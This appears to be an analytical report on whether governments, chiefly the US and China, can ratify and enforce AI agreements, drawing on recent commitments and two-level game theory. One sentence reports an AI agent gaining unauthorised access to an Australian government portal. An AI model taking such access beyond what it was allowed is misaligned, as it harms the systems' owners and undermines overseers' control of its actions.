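# Assessing whether foreign governments can ratify or enforce AI agreements

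## What has to be judged, and the AI commitments made so far

Governments have begun to negotiate over the military use of artificial intelligence (AI), AI accidents that could cross borders, and how companies should test their most capable systems. In such agreements, one government limits or discloses something because another promises to do the same, so before accepting, it has to judge whether its counterpart can keep that promise. Diplomats and intelligence analysts have long made such assessments in arms control, trade and climate policy. AI differs in that private companies do most of the work an agreement would restrain, so a leader's signature gives less assurance of compliance than it does for missiles the country's own army controls.

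The assessment has to answer three questions that people often confuse: whether the counterpart wants the agreement, whether it can get the agreement approved at home, and whether it can make its own companies, officials and soldiers comply. An assessor who has answered one of these still knows little about the others. A president may badly want a deal but lack the votes to approve it. A party leader who needs nobody's vote may still have little control over a provincial official whose budget depends on a local data centre. A government that could approve and enforce almost any agreement may want this one only until its rival has slowed down.

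### Four terms

*Ratification* here means any domestic decision needed before an agreement binds or takes effect. For a treaty in the United States, that is a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Elsewhere it may be the consent of a party leadership, or of an army that could refuse. Suppose two governments agree that AI companies must report very large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. In one country, parliament dissolves for an election before the vote, and the new parliament never takes up the bill. Only ratification has failed in this case, because the opposition did not object to the rule, the regulator had hired its staff and the companies were ready to report.

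*Enforcement* means a government making its own companies, agencies, local authorities and armed forces keep the agreement. Suppose the reporting rule did become law, and inspectors discover that the country's largest AI company hid a training run. The inspectors have the proof and the power to fine it, and no minister wants to leave the agreement. But the inspectors never impose the fine, because the company employs many people and the government would rather not trouble it.

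*Domestic capacity* covers the legal powers, staff, technical skill and information that a government needs to carry out an agreement. A country short of capacity might have ministers who press hard for compliance and an agency that punishes every violation it finds. But the agency finds few, because nobody on its staff can work out what a data centre has been computing from its power use and chip records. From abroad, this looks the same as the uncollected fine, because in both cases a hidden training run goes unpunished. Outside money and training can help an agency that lacks engineers, but not a government that is afraid of its own companies.

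*Political cohesion* is the degree to which those who could block or undermine an agreement accept it and will go on accepting it. For example, an agreement could pass and the agencies could enforce it competently for two years, while the armed forces comply without ever accepting it. If the leader then falls ill, the armed forces might persuade his successor to withdraw. An analyst who had judged everything else correctly on the day of signature would still have been wrong about whether the agreement would last.

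### Five commitments between the United States and China

The two governments have made five AI commitments that an analyst can work from, if a round of talks counts as one. None is a treaty or an executive agreement, which is an international agreement that a US president concludes without the Senate's two-thirds vote. At most they are political commitments, meaning public undertakings between governments that are not legally binding.

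| Commitment | Legal form | Whose approval it needed | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, 14 May 2024 | A meeting, with a separate account from each side | Nobody's beyond the two executives | Nothing; neither side promised any conduct |
| Lima statement, 16 November 2024 | Political commitment, in both governments' accounts | The two leaders, as heads of their armed forces | Leaving a decision to use nuclear weapons to an AI system |
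| Beijing summit, 13–15 May 2026 | Political commitment to hold talks | The two leaders | Refusing to hold the talks |
| Washington dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Political commitment, in two parallel texts | The two leaders; no legislature | Skipping the exchange due in November, or hiding an "incident", if the two sides ever define one |
| Shenzhen understanding, 19 November 2026 | Oral; US officials described it afterwards | The two leaders, as heads of their armed forces | Launching a "major" military operation with no human involved; "major" has no agreed meaning |

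The series began with a meeting in San Francisco in November 2023, where, according to Fudan University, then-President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Officials met in Geneva the following May. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that meeting as preparatory, with each side issuing its own official summary and no major substantive agreement on the public record. No second round took place before Biden left office.

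In Lima, six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the clearest of the five commitments, because it specifies one decision and who must make it. It also required little change, at least from the United States, which had made human control its nuclear policy in 2022. Nobody outside the two command systems can check whether either side keeps to it. Biden had two months left in office when he made the commitment, and a political commitment does not bind a successor.

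Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted US-China talks on AI after what the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* calls a two-year freeze. From the start, the two governments described the result differently. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of coming talks on "AI protocols" and ranked them among the three most important achievements of the visit. In ordinary diplomatic use, a protocol contains rules, while a dialogue only commits its members to meet.

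### The two texts of September 2026

The Washington commitments grew out of trade negotiations. According to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the two countries' economic teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September and agreed that the teams' leaders, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, would establish an AI dialogue under the existing trade mechanism. The ministry said the two had already held a first session. Xi's state visit ended on 25 September, and by the next day both governments had published what they had agreed.

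*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the two texts together, and they match almost word for word. Both describe a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Negotiators had evidently agreed on common wording, so the remaining differences are worth examining.

One difference is the date of the next exchange. The White House said "by November 2026" and China's State Council said "in November 2026", so a meeting on 20 November would satisfy the Chinese text but, on a strict reading, miss the American deadline. The difference was probably unintentional, and China's commerce ministry gave the date as "before the end of November".

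A more telling difference is the name of the technology. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), lists the two leaders' agreement to use that term among the results of the visit. The Chinese text uses "AI" wherever the American text uses "SI". When asked about it, China's foreign ministry replied that China "respects the US side's wording", and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* noted that China had neither confirmed nor denied Trump's version of the conversation. US officials thus presented the term as a joint decision, while Chinese officials treated it as an American preference. The wording itself matters little, but the episode shows that a US announcement of an agreement is weak evidence of Chinese consent, and after Shenzhen such an announcement was nearly the only evidence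 available.

The two governments also attach different purposes to the same dialogue. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Two days after the US government published its fact sheet, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone and repeated that China wants the United Nations to have the central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

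The incident channel sounds like the firmer half of the package, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, mentions comparisons with the Cold War "red telephone". But he also found it unclear which incidents would justify a call, or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, but that standard settles little. In June 2026, for example, an agent (an AI system that acts on its own over many steps) built by the US company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. The victim was a third country and no armed force was involved, and the published texts do not make clear whether Washington would owe Beijing a warning about such an event. As of mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks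 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Until the two sides define an incident, a government that keeps quiet about an event can always claim it was not serious enough to report. Even this modest channel requires some domestic capacity, because a government can only warn of an accident it knows about, and it will often know only if the company has told it.

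Analysts disagree about how much more the dialogue should attempt. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks it could become a crisis-management mechanism in which the two governments define red lines on matters such as cyber operations, biosecurity and autonomous military escalation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that this is more than can reasonably be hoped for in the next phase, and proposes regular contact between technical experts from key agencies, with no trading of concessions. Bessent's plans lie somewhere in between. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither country would need to ratify an exchange of testing methods,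 but red lines on cyber operations would need the assent of the agencies that conduct them.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI. No written statement released after the talks included the rule, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An oral agreement can be binding under international law, but only if both parties intend it to be, and nothing in Bessent's description suggests they did.

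Bessent's description also contains several rules that differ considerably in scope. In the interview, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Some ships have defensive guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without a sailor's involvement. A rule covering any military decision would forbid such a gun from firing automatically, while a rule covering only major operations would allow it, and perhaps also allow a swarm of drones to pick its own targets once an officer has ordered the attack. A commander who wanted to obey could not tell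 from Bessent's words which of these systems to switch off.

China's public account was vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", a line that Rediff (2026) printed beside Bessent's version. As quoted there, Xi was making a proposal about AI in general and mentioned neither armed forces nor an agreement. After the September dispute over "super intelligence", this gap is a reason to discount the American account. But China had already accepted in Lima that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and a broader military version would be a natural next step. Most likely, the two leaders did talk about human control and found no disagreement, and Bessent then made the conversation sound more definite than it was.

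Trump's remarks leave the US position unclear. On 20 November he spoke of "joint guardrails", Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* for The Epoch Times. The White House had not answered the newspaper's request for details by the time of publication. In Shenzhen, Trump had also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

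Both leaders command their armed forces and could issue the rule as an order, so approval is not the obstacle. An order would not guarantee that the forces build and use their weapons accordingly, and in September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Congress could require human judgement by law, which would make the requirement harder for a later president to drop. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to do this in June, but Frudd notes that neither has passed.

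Officials from the US and Chinese defence departments now have a place to discuss such things. A working group on crisis communication first met in Washington on 2–3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which cites a South China Morning Post report, though the Pentagon gave no details of specific agreements. The same article says China suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Contacts remained limited even after the two sides agreed to reopen it in November 2023.

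The dialogue has met once, in September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry. Public reporting up to 28 November contains no sign of the further session due that month, unless the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen counts as one. It also contains no sign that either government has sent a warning through the incident channel, but this is weak evidence that none was sent, because the channel is meant for discreet warnings. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

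### Why the judgement matters

None of the five commitments needed legislative approval or required a company to change what it does. They are evidence that both governments want to talk, but almost no evidence of whether either could ratify and enforce something more demanding, such as a cap on training runs. A government considering such a cap has to judge the other side's ability to ratify and enforce it from other evidence. If it overestimates that ability, its own laboratories hold back while the other side's continue, and it may never regain the lead. If it is too pessimistic, it turns down an agreement that would have held, and both sides still face the risks they were negotiating to reduce.

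Simple arithmetic shows how the three questions affect the decision to sign. Let *G* be what a government gains if both sides keep an agreement, and *L* what it loses if it alone keeps the agreement, both relative to having no agreement. If the counterpart will keep the agreement with probability *p*, signing is worthwhile when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is three times *G*, *p* has to exceed 75%.

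Now suppose that restraint begins at signature, before approval at home is complete. An analyst estimates a 90% chance that the counterpart sincerely wants the deal, an 80% chance of approval if it does, and a 70% chance of obedience after approval. The chance of all three is about 50%. Someone who looked only at sincerity would report 90% and wrongly advise signing. It is just as easy to be too pessimistic. If the true chances of approval and obedience were both 95%, the combined chance would be about 81%, and relying on the analyst's lower estimates would mean rejecting a good agreement.

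The loss *L* depends partly on the terms the two sides negotiate. They can restrain themselves in small steps, or agree on inspections that expose a breach early. If such terms reduced *L* to equal *G*, the required probability of the counterpart keeping its word would fall from 75% to 50%, and the counterpart with even odds of doing so would be just about worth signing with.

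## Theory: how approval at home limits what a government can promise

The 80% chance of approval in that calculation was invented. Political scientists have studied for decades what raises or lowers the real chance, and most of their models build on Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988).

### Two tables

Putnam pictured a national leader who has to play at two tables at once. Foreign leaders sit at one, and legislators, government agencies, interest groups and his own political advisers sit at the other. A move that makes sense at one table, such as giving up territory or letting energy prices rise, can lose him his seat at the other.

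Putnam split international negotiations into two stages to make them easier to analyse. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, then each takes it home to be accepted or rejected by those whose consent it needs. They cannot amend it without reopening the talks, because both countries have to approve the same text. Their choice is between this agreement and none, so a legislator who dislikes a deal may still vote for it if having no deal looks worse. In practice the stages overlap. Leaders consult their own side before talks begin, and talks sometimes collapse because everyone can see that approval would fail. Putnam's example is the arms-for-hostages deal between the United States and Iran, which both governments seem to have wanted but which collapsed as soon as it became public.

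A country's *win-set* is the set of all agreements that would win approval there. Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

Putnam also counted informal resistance, so he would say that ratification has failed if a government promises its foreign lenders to cut spending and the trade unions refuse to cooperate. For AI agreements, "enforcement" is the more useful word for this. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) starts from the observation that formal ratification is rare and treats voters as the constraint instead. Leaders have to please voters to stay in office, so voters affect which agreements leaders make even when they aren't asked to approve them. On the American side, this electoral pressure is the nearest thing to public approval that the five AI commitments with China have faced.

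### A small win-set is a risk and an advantage

Suppose that countries X and Y have agreed to cap the total computing power their companies may use to train new AI models, and must now divide it. X's parliament would approve any deal that gives X at least 40%. Y's parliament has 100 members, of whom 55 would accept a share of 30% or more for Y, another 15 want at least 50%, and the other 30 insist on at least 70%. The share Y's negotiator must secure therefore depends on how large a majority Y's constitution requires.

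The chart below redraws Putnam's one-dimensional figure with these numbers. Each bar covers the shares for X that a country could approve.

```
X's share (%)         0    10   20   30   40   50   60   70   80   90   100
X, simple majority                        ===============================
Y, simple majority    ====================================
Y, two-thirds         ==========================
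Y, unanimity          ================
```

If Y needs only a simple majority, both parliaments could approve any share for X between 40% and 70%, and negotiators who split the difference would give X 55%. If Y needs a two-thirds majority, the range shrinks to between 40% and 50%, and splitting the difference gives X 45%. Y gains ten points because its parliament is harder to satisfy. But if Y needs unanimity, it requires 70% while X requires 40%, so no deal is possible.

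A larger win-set makes agreement more likely, but it also lets the other side push a negotiator further. If an assessor reports that a foreign leader "can get anything through", approval is likely, but the leader will struggle to refuse a demand by pointing to opposition at home.

The size of a win-set depends on more than voting rules. Putnam put particular weight on what people expect to lose if there is no agreement, because those who would lose little can be choosy about terms. He therefore expected self-sufficient countries to have smaller win-sets, make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. By the same reasoning, an AI limit should be hard to get approved in both the United States and China, whose AI industries could each carry on without one, unless an accident makes people expect greater losses from carrying on. Strong party discipline widens a win-set, since a leader can count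 on more votes for whatever agreement he brings back. Publicity often narrows it by drawing in groups that would lose little if the talks failed.

Leaders can also win support by offering benefits. President Jimmy Carter's White House offered public works projects to wavering senators to get the Panama Canal Treaty approved. Foreign governments can do something similar through the terms they offer, and Putnam advises valuing a concession by the votes it changes. A trade concession worth billions does nothing for approval if it benefits only people who already supported the deal, while a much smaller one might win the deciding vote.

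### When a divided country can accept more

Putnam constructed a simple case in which a united country is not the easier partner, though most people would expect it to be. Suppose one government would accept either of two agreements, one that caps the size of AI training runs and one that allows inspections of data centres. In the first version, 45 of the 100 members of the other country's parliament want the cap but prefer no deal to inspections. Another 45 want inspections but prefer no deal to the cap. The remaining ten prefer inspections but would take either agreement over no deal.

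In the second version, 90 members want the cap and would rather have no deal than inspections, and the same ten would take either.

| Parliament | Votes for the cap, against no deal | Votes for inspections, against no deal |
|---|---|---|
| Divided (45/45/10) | 55 to 45 | 55 to 45 |
| Nearly united (90/10) | 100 to 0 | 10 to 90 |

The divided parliament would approve either agreement, while the nearly united one would approve only the cap. A foreign government that cares mainly about inspections would therefore do better to negotiate with the divided parliament. Given a free choice, the divided parliament would choose inspections over the cap by 55 to 45, but a foreign government that insisted on the cap could still get it approved.

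The result depends on the ten flexible members and the simple-majority rule. Under a two-thirds rule like the US Senate's, 55 votes are too few for either agreement, while the nearly united parliament still approves the cap. Both agreements could get two-thirds support only if at least 34 of the 100 members preferred each one to no agreement. This kind of division would therefore help an American treaty less than a measure that needs only a simple majority.

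Putnam's example was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, before which the United States and others wanted West Germany to stimulate its economy. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt resisted in public to the end, but in private he favoured more stimulus, as did officials in his own office and the economics ministry. The finance ministry, his coalition partners and the central bank were blocking it. Foreign demands gave him a reason to do what he already wanted to do. He agreed to a stimulus worth 1% of national output, as part of a package in which Carter promised to free domestic oil prices and Japan promised to aim for 7% growth. The three governments carried out virtually everything they had pledged. An AI regulator that had failed to persuade its own ministers to make companies report large training runs might likewise welcome a foreign government's demand for such reporting. But Putnam warned that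 pressure tends to backfire when people see its source as an adversary, which limits how far Washington and Beijing could use this method on each other.

Division blocks agreement when everyone at home wants the same thing and they differ only over how much they would risk to get it, because each additional hardliner can only make approval less likely. In the computing example, all 100 members of Y's parliament want the largest possible share for Y, and none sympathizes with X's demands. The 30 who hold out for 70% mind less if the talks fail. Putnam placed the American-Soviet talks on limiting nuclear weapons in this group, because nobody at home complains that their negotiator made the other side disarm too much.

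An AI agreement could unite or divide people at home, depending on what it restricts. A cap on each country's computing power would probably unite them behind getting a larger share. Rules on testing models before release would divide them, because some companies already test heavily and would like their competitors to bear the same cost. An analyst who counts the factions in a foreign capital should therefore also find out whether each would prefer the agreement to no deal.

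### Broken promises of two kinds

Putnam distinguished two ways a government can break its word. In *voluntary defection*, it could keep its promise but chooses not to, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by cheating whatever the other does. In *involuntary defection*, the leader wants to keep the promise but cannot get the approval or cooperation needed at home. In the trade negotiations of the 1960s, for example, American officials agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a method of setting customs duties, but Congress refused to go along. A few years later the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Sato, could not keep a promise on textiles he had made to President Richard Nixon.

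The threat of retaliation, or the prospect of many future deals, can keep a government from cheating, but neither helps a prime minister who lacks the votes to approve an agreement. He needs terms that are easier to approve, or more time. The Bonn negotiators worried mostly about leaders lacking support at home. The American delegation worked hard to persuade the others that Congress severely limited what Carter could promise on energy, but that he could deliver what he did promise.

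Outsiders struggle to tell the two kinds apart because the visible result is often the same, such as a bill that does not pass or reports on training runs that do not arrive. A leader who has changed his mind also has good reason to blame his parliament, since other governments will forgive a lost vote more readily than a lie. He can even arrange to lose the vote, for example by sending the agreement to parliament in the last week of the session or declining to call in favours for it, and nobody abroad could be sure how hard he had tried.

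A deal can lie inside both win-sets and still fail because one of the negotiators rejects it. Putnam explains the US Senate's failure to approve the Treaty of Versailles this way. By his account, perhaps 80% of the Senate would have ratified the treaty with certain reservations attached, and Britain and France could have accepted those reservations. President Woodrow Wilson rejected them, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." A foreign observer might have concluded instead that Wilson had been unable to deliver the treaty.

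### Why governments plead weakness

A negotiator with a small win-set can say that he would love to agree but could never get the deal accepted at home. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why this works in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller sees the contract, he can only take $16,000 or keep the house, so the buyer gains by giving up his freedom to pay more.

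Schelling saw the same logic in American foreign policy. If the president is free to negotiate whatever he likes, other governments expect him to give way in the end. But when a law fixes his position and Congress will not meet in time to change it, they know he cannot concede more.

The tactic has limits, all of which apply to AI talks. It works only if the other side sees the constraint and believes it is real. The other side may also bypass the negotiator and approach whoever imposed the constraint. In the house example, the seller could pay the third person to cancel the bet, and Putnam noted that Japanese officials visited Capitol Hill to loosen the limits on what an American administration could offer. Both sides may also constrain themselves at once. If X's parliament passes a law requiring 60% of the computing power for X and Y's passes one requiring 50% for Y, neither negotiator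 can compromise and both sides lose the agreement.

A real constraint at home is an asset in bargaining, so negotiators have a reason to exaggerate theirs. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a foreign negotiator faces a real constraint, and that negotiators claim to face one 90% of the time when they do and 60% of the time when they don't. In 100 such negotiations, she should expect 45 true claims (90% of 50) and 30 false ones (60% of 50). So 45 of the 75 claims are true, and after hearing one she should raise her estimate from 50% to 60%.

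In this example, silence is better evidence than a complaint. Of the 100 negotiators, 25 say nothing about a constraint, and only five of those have one. An analyst who expected to hear the complaint and did not should lower the probability she assigns to a constraint from 50% to 20%.

A second plea may add nothing if, for example, the foreign minister repeats what the president said because the president's office told him to. The analyst would learn more from something an unconstrained government would rarely do. Putnam suggested that a negotiator could put a trial agreement to a vote at home to show that it fails. If a constrained government would lose such a vote in 40% of cases, and an unconstrained one would stage a defeat in only 5%, one lost vote would raise the estimated probability that the government is constrained from 50% to 89%.

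It also helps if a negotiator says what he can deliver as well as what he cannot. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to see Schmidt, and Carter later explained his own difficulties to Schmidt at length. Schmidt came away convinced that Carter could not free oil prices at once but could do so by 1981. A government that invented a constraint could make a similar claim, but it would have to name a date, and its partners could later hold it to that.

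Y's government also has a motive to mislead. If it is unsure whether X will ratify, it can ask for something extra to make up for the risk, so it may express more doubt about X's parliament than it feels. A government that says publicly that a rival "can't deliver" is sometimes only asking for better terms.

### What changes when nobody is sure

Putnam's figure assumes that everyone knows where the win-sets end. If they did, no negotiator would bring home an agreement that his parliament was going to reject. To explain why ratification fails, a model must assume that at least one party lacks some information, and it matters a great deal which party that is.

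Iida's *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (1993) turns Putnam's argument into a formal game and compares two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, a negotiator knows what her own parliament will accept, but the foreign side does not. The constraint may or may not improve her bargaining position, but it does not endanger ratification, because she will not sign an agreement her parliament would reject. The worst result is that the talks fail. In the second, negotiators are unsure what their own parliaments will accept, so they may sign an agreement that then fails at home. The constraint may still leave a negotiator better off on average than she would be without it, because the better terms can outweigh the occasional failed ratification.

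An assessor therefore also needs to know how well the counterpart's leaders understand the people who must approve the agreement, which is easy to overlook. A president's confident promise deserves more trust if the president has counted the votes. AI is a difficult case because few legislators have ever had to take a position on a cap on training runs, and many may not have one yet.

Iida built a second model in 1996. As Humphreys describes it in *Strategic Ratification*, two countries divide a dollar and each domestic voter has a minimum share that the country must receive, so approval depends on the middle voter's minimum. A government that polls its legislators before the talks to find this minimum may underestimate the country's win-set, because a legislator who expects his answer to shape the negotiation can say he would reject a moderate deal that he would in fact accept, in the hope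 of getting a better one.

Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, added elections to the theory. In their model without an election, Schelling's point holds within a limit: a president can use a tough legislature to win concessions, as long as it is not too tough. An election makes the president less sure what the legislature will want. Greater disagreement between the two then makes ratification more likely to fail, makes the expected agreement more protectionist, and reduces the president's influence over the foreign government, whereas Schelling saw division at home as an advantage. The model concerns tariffs, but a president who signs an AI treaty shortly before a Senate election would face the same uncertainty.

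Humphreys found more support for Schelling's point by changing an assumption that most earlier models share, that legislators compare a deal only with the present situation, as if nobody would ever offer them another. In his model, two negotiators take turns making offers, and a third player, the ratifier, can turn down a deal she likes because she expects a better one next time. He looked at cases in which she prefers every possible agreement to the present situation, where the older models imply that her approval makes no difference. He found that the need for her approval helps her country's negotiator across a very wide range of cases, with exceptions when negotiators are very impatient and the thing they are dividing is hard to split.

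The two results are compatible because Humphreys's model has no election and no uncertainty about what the legislature wants. For an assessor, the difference between them is mainly a reason not to quote Schelling as a law. Domestic opposition will mostly affect the terms if approval comes soon after signature and the counterpart knows its legislature, but it also threatens the agreement itself if an election or a long delay comes between signature and approval. Humphreys's model also complicates the work of intelligence analysts, because a senator who calls an AI agreement unacceptable may be telling the truth about how he will vote this month and still prefer the agreement to nothing.

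### Approval in one-party states

Leaders who don't face competitive elections answer to fewer people, so their win-set should be larger and their promises easier to approve. Putnam added that this makes diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship less believable when they claim that opinion at home rules out a deal. If unconstrained governments make this claim as often as constrained ones, an analyst can't use it to tell which kind she is dealing with.

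But approval can depend on unelected people. In 1930 Japan, Britain and the United States signed the London Naval Treaty, which limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan had competing parties and an elected parliament, where the government had a majority. The threat to the treaty came from the navy's general staff, who believed the limits were too low and argued that the cabinet had infringed the emperor's command of the armed forces. Putnam notes that the Japanese constitution, as people then read it, gave the military a special role in ratification.

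Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi's government got the treaty ratified that October. In November a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who later died of his wounds. At the end of 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the system of naval limits. A foreign analyst who counted seats in parliament would have correctly predicted ratification but missed the opposition that made the treaty fragile.

Political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues that foreigners can learn something about the domestic constraints on China's leaders from how they treat nationalist protests. A street protest against a foreign country is dangerous for the government because the crowd may turn on its own leaders and becomes harder to disperse as it grows. Leaders who allow one therefore show that a concession would hurt them politically at home, while stopping one early shows that they are willing to accept some domestic anger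 to keep relations calm. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, the authorities let crowds gather outside US diplomatic buildings. In April 2001, when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, they kept protesters off the streets.

The argument gives an analyst something to observe, which a diplomat's complaint does not. Its weak point is the assumption that the crowd is hard to control. If officials arranged the buses that brought the students, a foreign government may reasonably conclude that they can also send the students home, and treat the protest as one more plea of weakness. Looking back on the 1954 settlement of the Trieste border dispute, a Yugoslav negotiator dismissed the difficulty of persuading angry Slovenes to accept it, saying that the government "can always influence public opinion if it wants to". Leaders may also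 allow a protest for reasons unrelated to the talks, such as letting people vent their anger before it turns on the leaders themselves.

The method is also less suited to a limit on computing power, which is unlikely to bring people into the streets as territorial disputes and insults to the nation do. Chinese opposition to such a limit would more likely come from ministries, companies or the armed forces, and would be hard to see from outside. An analyst could therefore learn very little from an absence of protest, which would be almost as likely if Xi Jinping faced serious resistance as if he faced none.

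### The missing number

None of these theories gives the size of any country's win-set. Putnam acknowledged that a testable version of his theory would first need a theory of who holds power at home and what they want, and he left that choice to others. He had criticised earlier scholars for explaining foreign policy by "state strength", a quality so hard to measure that their explanations risked being circular. Blaming a failed agreement on a small win-set carries the same risk unless someone recorded the win-set's size beforehand.

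Even a vote shows only whether one agreement was acceptable on one day. In the computing example under the two-thirds rule, the outcome depends on the 15 members of Y's parliament who want at least half of the total. An analyst in X who mistook them for moderates would recommend a split of 55% for X and 45% for Y. Even if she understood every model described here, the deal would fail, with 55 of the 67 votes it needed.

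## Evidence from statements: what governments and AI laboratories say about each other

Officials and executives often say in public whether they trust another country to keep its word. These statements usually reveal more about the speaker's own side than about the other country. If a US official says that China always cheats, listeners learn mainly that he would oppose an AI agreement without inspections. If enough of his colleagues think the same, the set of agreements the US could ratify (its win-set) is smaller, whether or not they are right about China. The remark may therefore be more useful to a Chinese analyst assessing the US than to an American analyst assessing China.

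### Trump on Chinese guardrails

Ross Douthat interviewed Trump for CBS's *60 Minutes* on 6 November 2026, three days after midterm elections in which, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), the Republicans lost both the House and the Senate. When Douthat raised AI, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails but would not let them put the United States in "a deep second position". Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes him as then adding, "China has no guardrails, by the way." The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* paraphrased this as a claim that China had "no such restrictions", which sounds more precise than what he said.

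Taken literally, the claim is false, since China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023. Trump may have meant that no Chinese rule slows down the most advanced work. That would be a claim about enforcement and harder to dismiss, but he gave no evidence for it. The original claim also suited him, because American limits look foolish if the main rival has none. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reported that in September he had called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

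Douthat objected that a totalitarian state is a guardrail in itself, and accounts differ on who then said that in China "whatever Xi says goes". Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) attributes the remark to Douthat and has Trump reply that his own power is "pretty strong, but it's not quite that strong". Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* attributes the remark to Trump. If Lautier is right, Trump believes that Xi can enforce anything he agrees to, so only Xi's intentions matter. Freedom Bunker's version is more likely because it follows the English exchange more closely, and in that version Trump only went along with Douthat's description.

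Trump's most informative remarks were about the United States. He said the Justice Department could manage the risks of AI. According to Freedom Bunker, he described a call in which the department told a leading AI executive to "get ready to go to jail", and he agreed with Douthat that the executive had then changed course completely. A Chinese official could take this as evidence that a US president can make an AI company obey without a new law. But Trump did not name the company or the offence, so outsiders cannot check the story, and a threat from one president's Justice Department may have no force under the next president.

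### A glitch or a decision

Trump's officials have said much more about Chinese promises on trade than about Chinese promises on AI. At the end of May 2025, Trump said China had "totally violated" a trade truce that was only a few weeks old, but did not say how. Two days later, Bessent said China was withholding critical minerals it had agreed to release, and added that "maybe it's a glitch in the Chinese system, maybe it's intentional" (WTOP News, *Bessent 'confident' U.S.-China trade details 'will be ironed out'*, 2025).

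A glitch would be a failure of enforcement or capacity, while an intentional delay would be voluntary defection. Bessent expected to know more once Trump had spoken to Xi, which was a reasonable test. If Xi had ordered the delay, he could end it within days, but if export officials had been slow, the call would help only gradually because they would still have the same backlog of licence applications. The test isn't perfect, because a leader can also lift a deliberate blockade slowly and blame the paperwork.

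Bessent also complained that China was holding back products that industry in India and Europe needed, and called this the behaviour of an unreliable partner. An innocent backlog in a licensing office would explain the delays about as well, because it would affect everyone's shipments, including those to India and Europe, which were not parties to the truce.

By December 2025, Bessent was saying that China had so far honored everything it had negotiated with Washington, according to O Povo's *Bessent destaca compromisso da China em acordos com EUA* (2025). He had led the American side in those negotiations, so he was also vouching for his own work.

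After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Peter Navarro, Trump's senior adviser on trade and manufacturing, took the opposite view in *China Has Shown Us Who They Are*. He proposed the rule "Don't trust. Only verify" and listed promises he said China had broken: to stop stealing intellectual property, to trade fairly after joining the World Trade Organization, to stop fentanyl exports and not to militarise the South China Sea.

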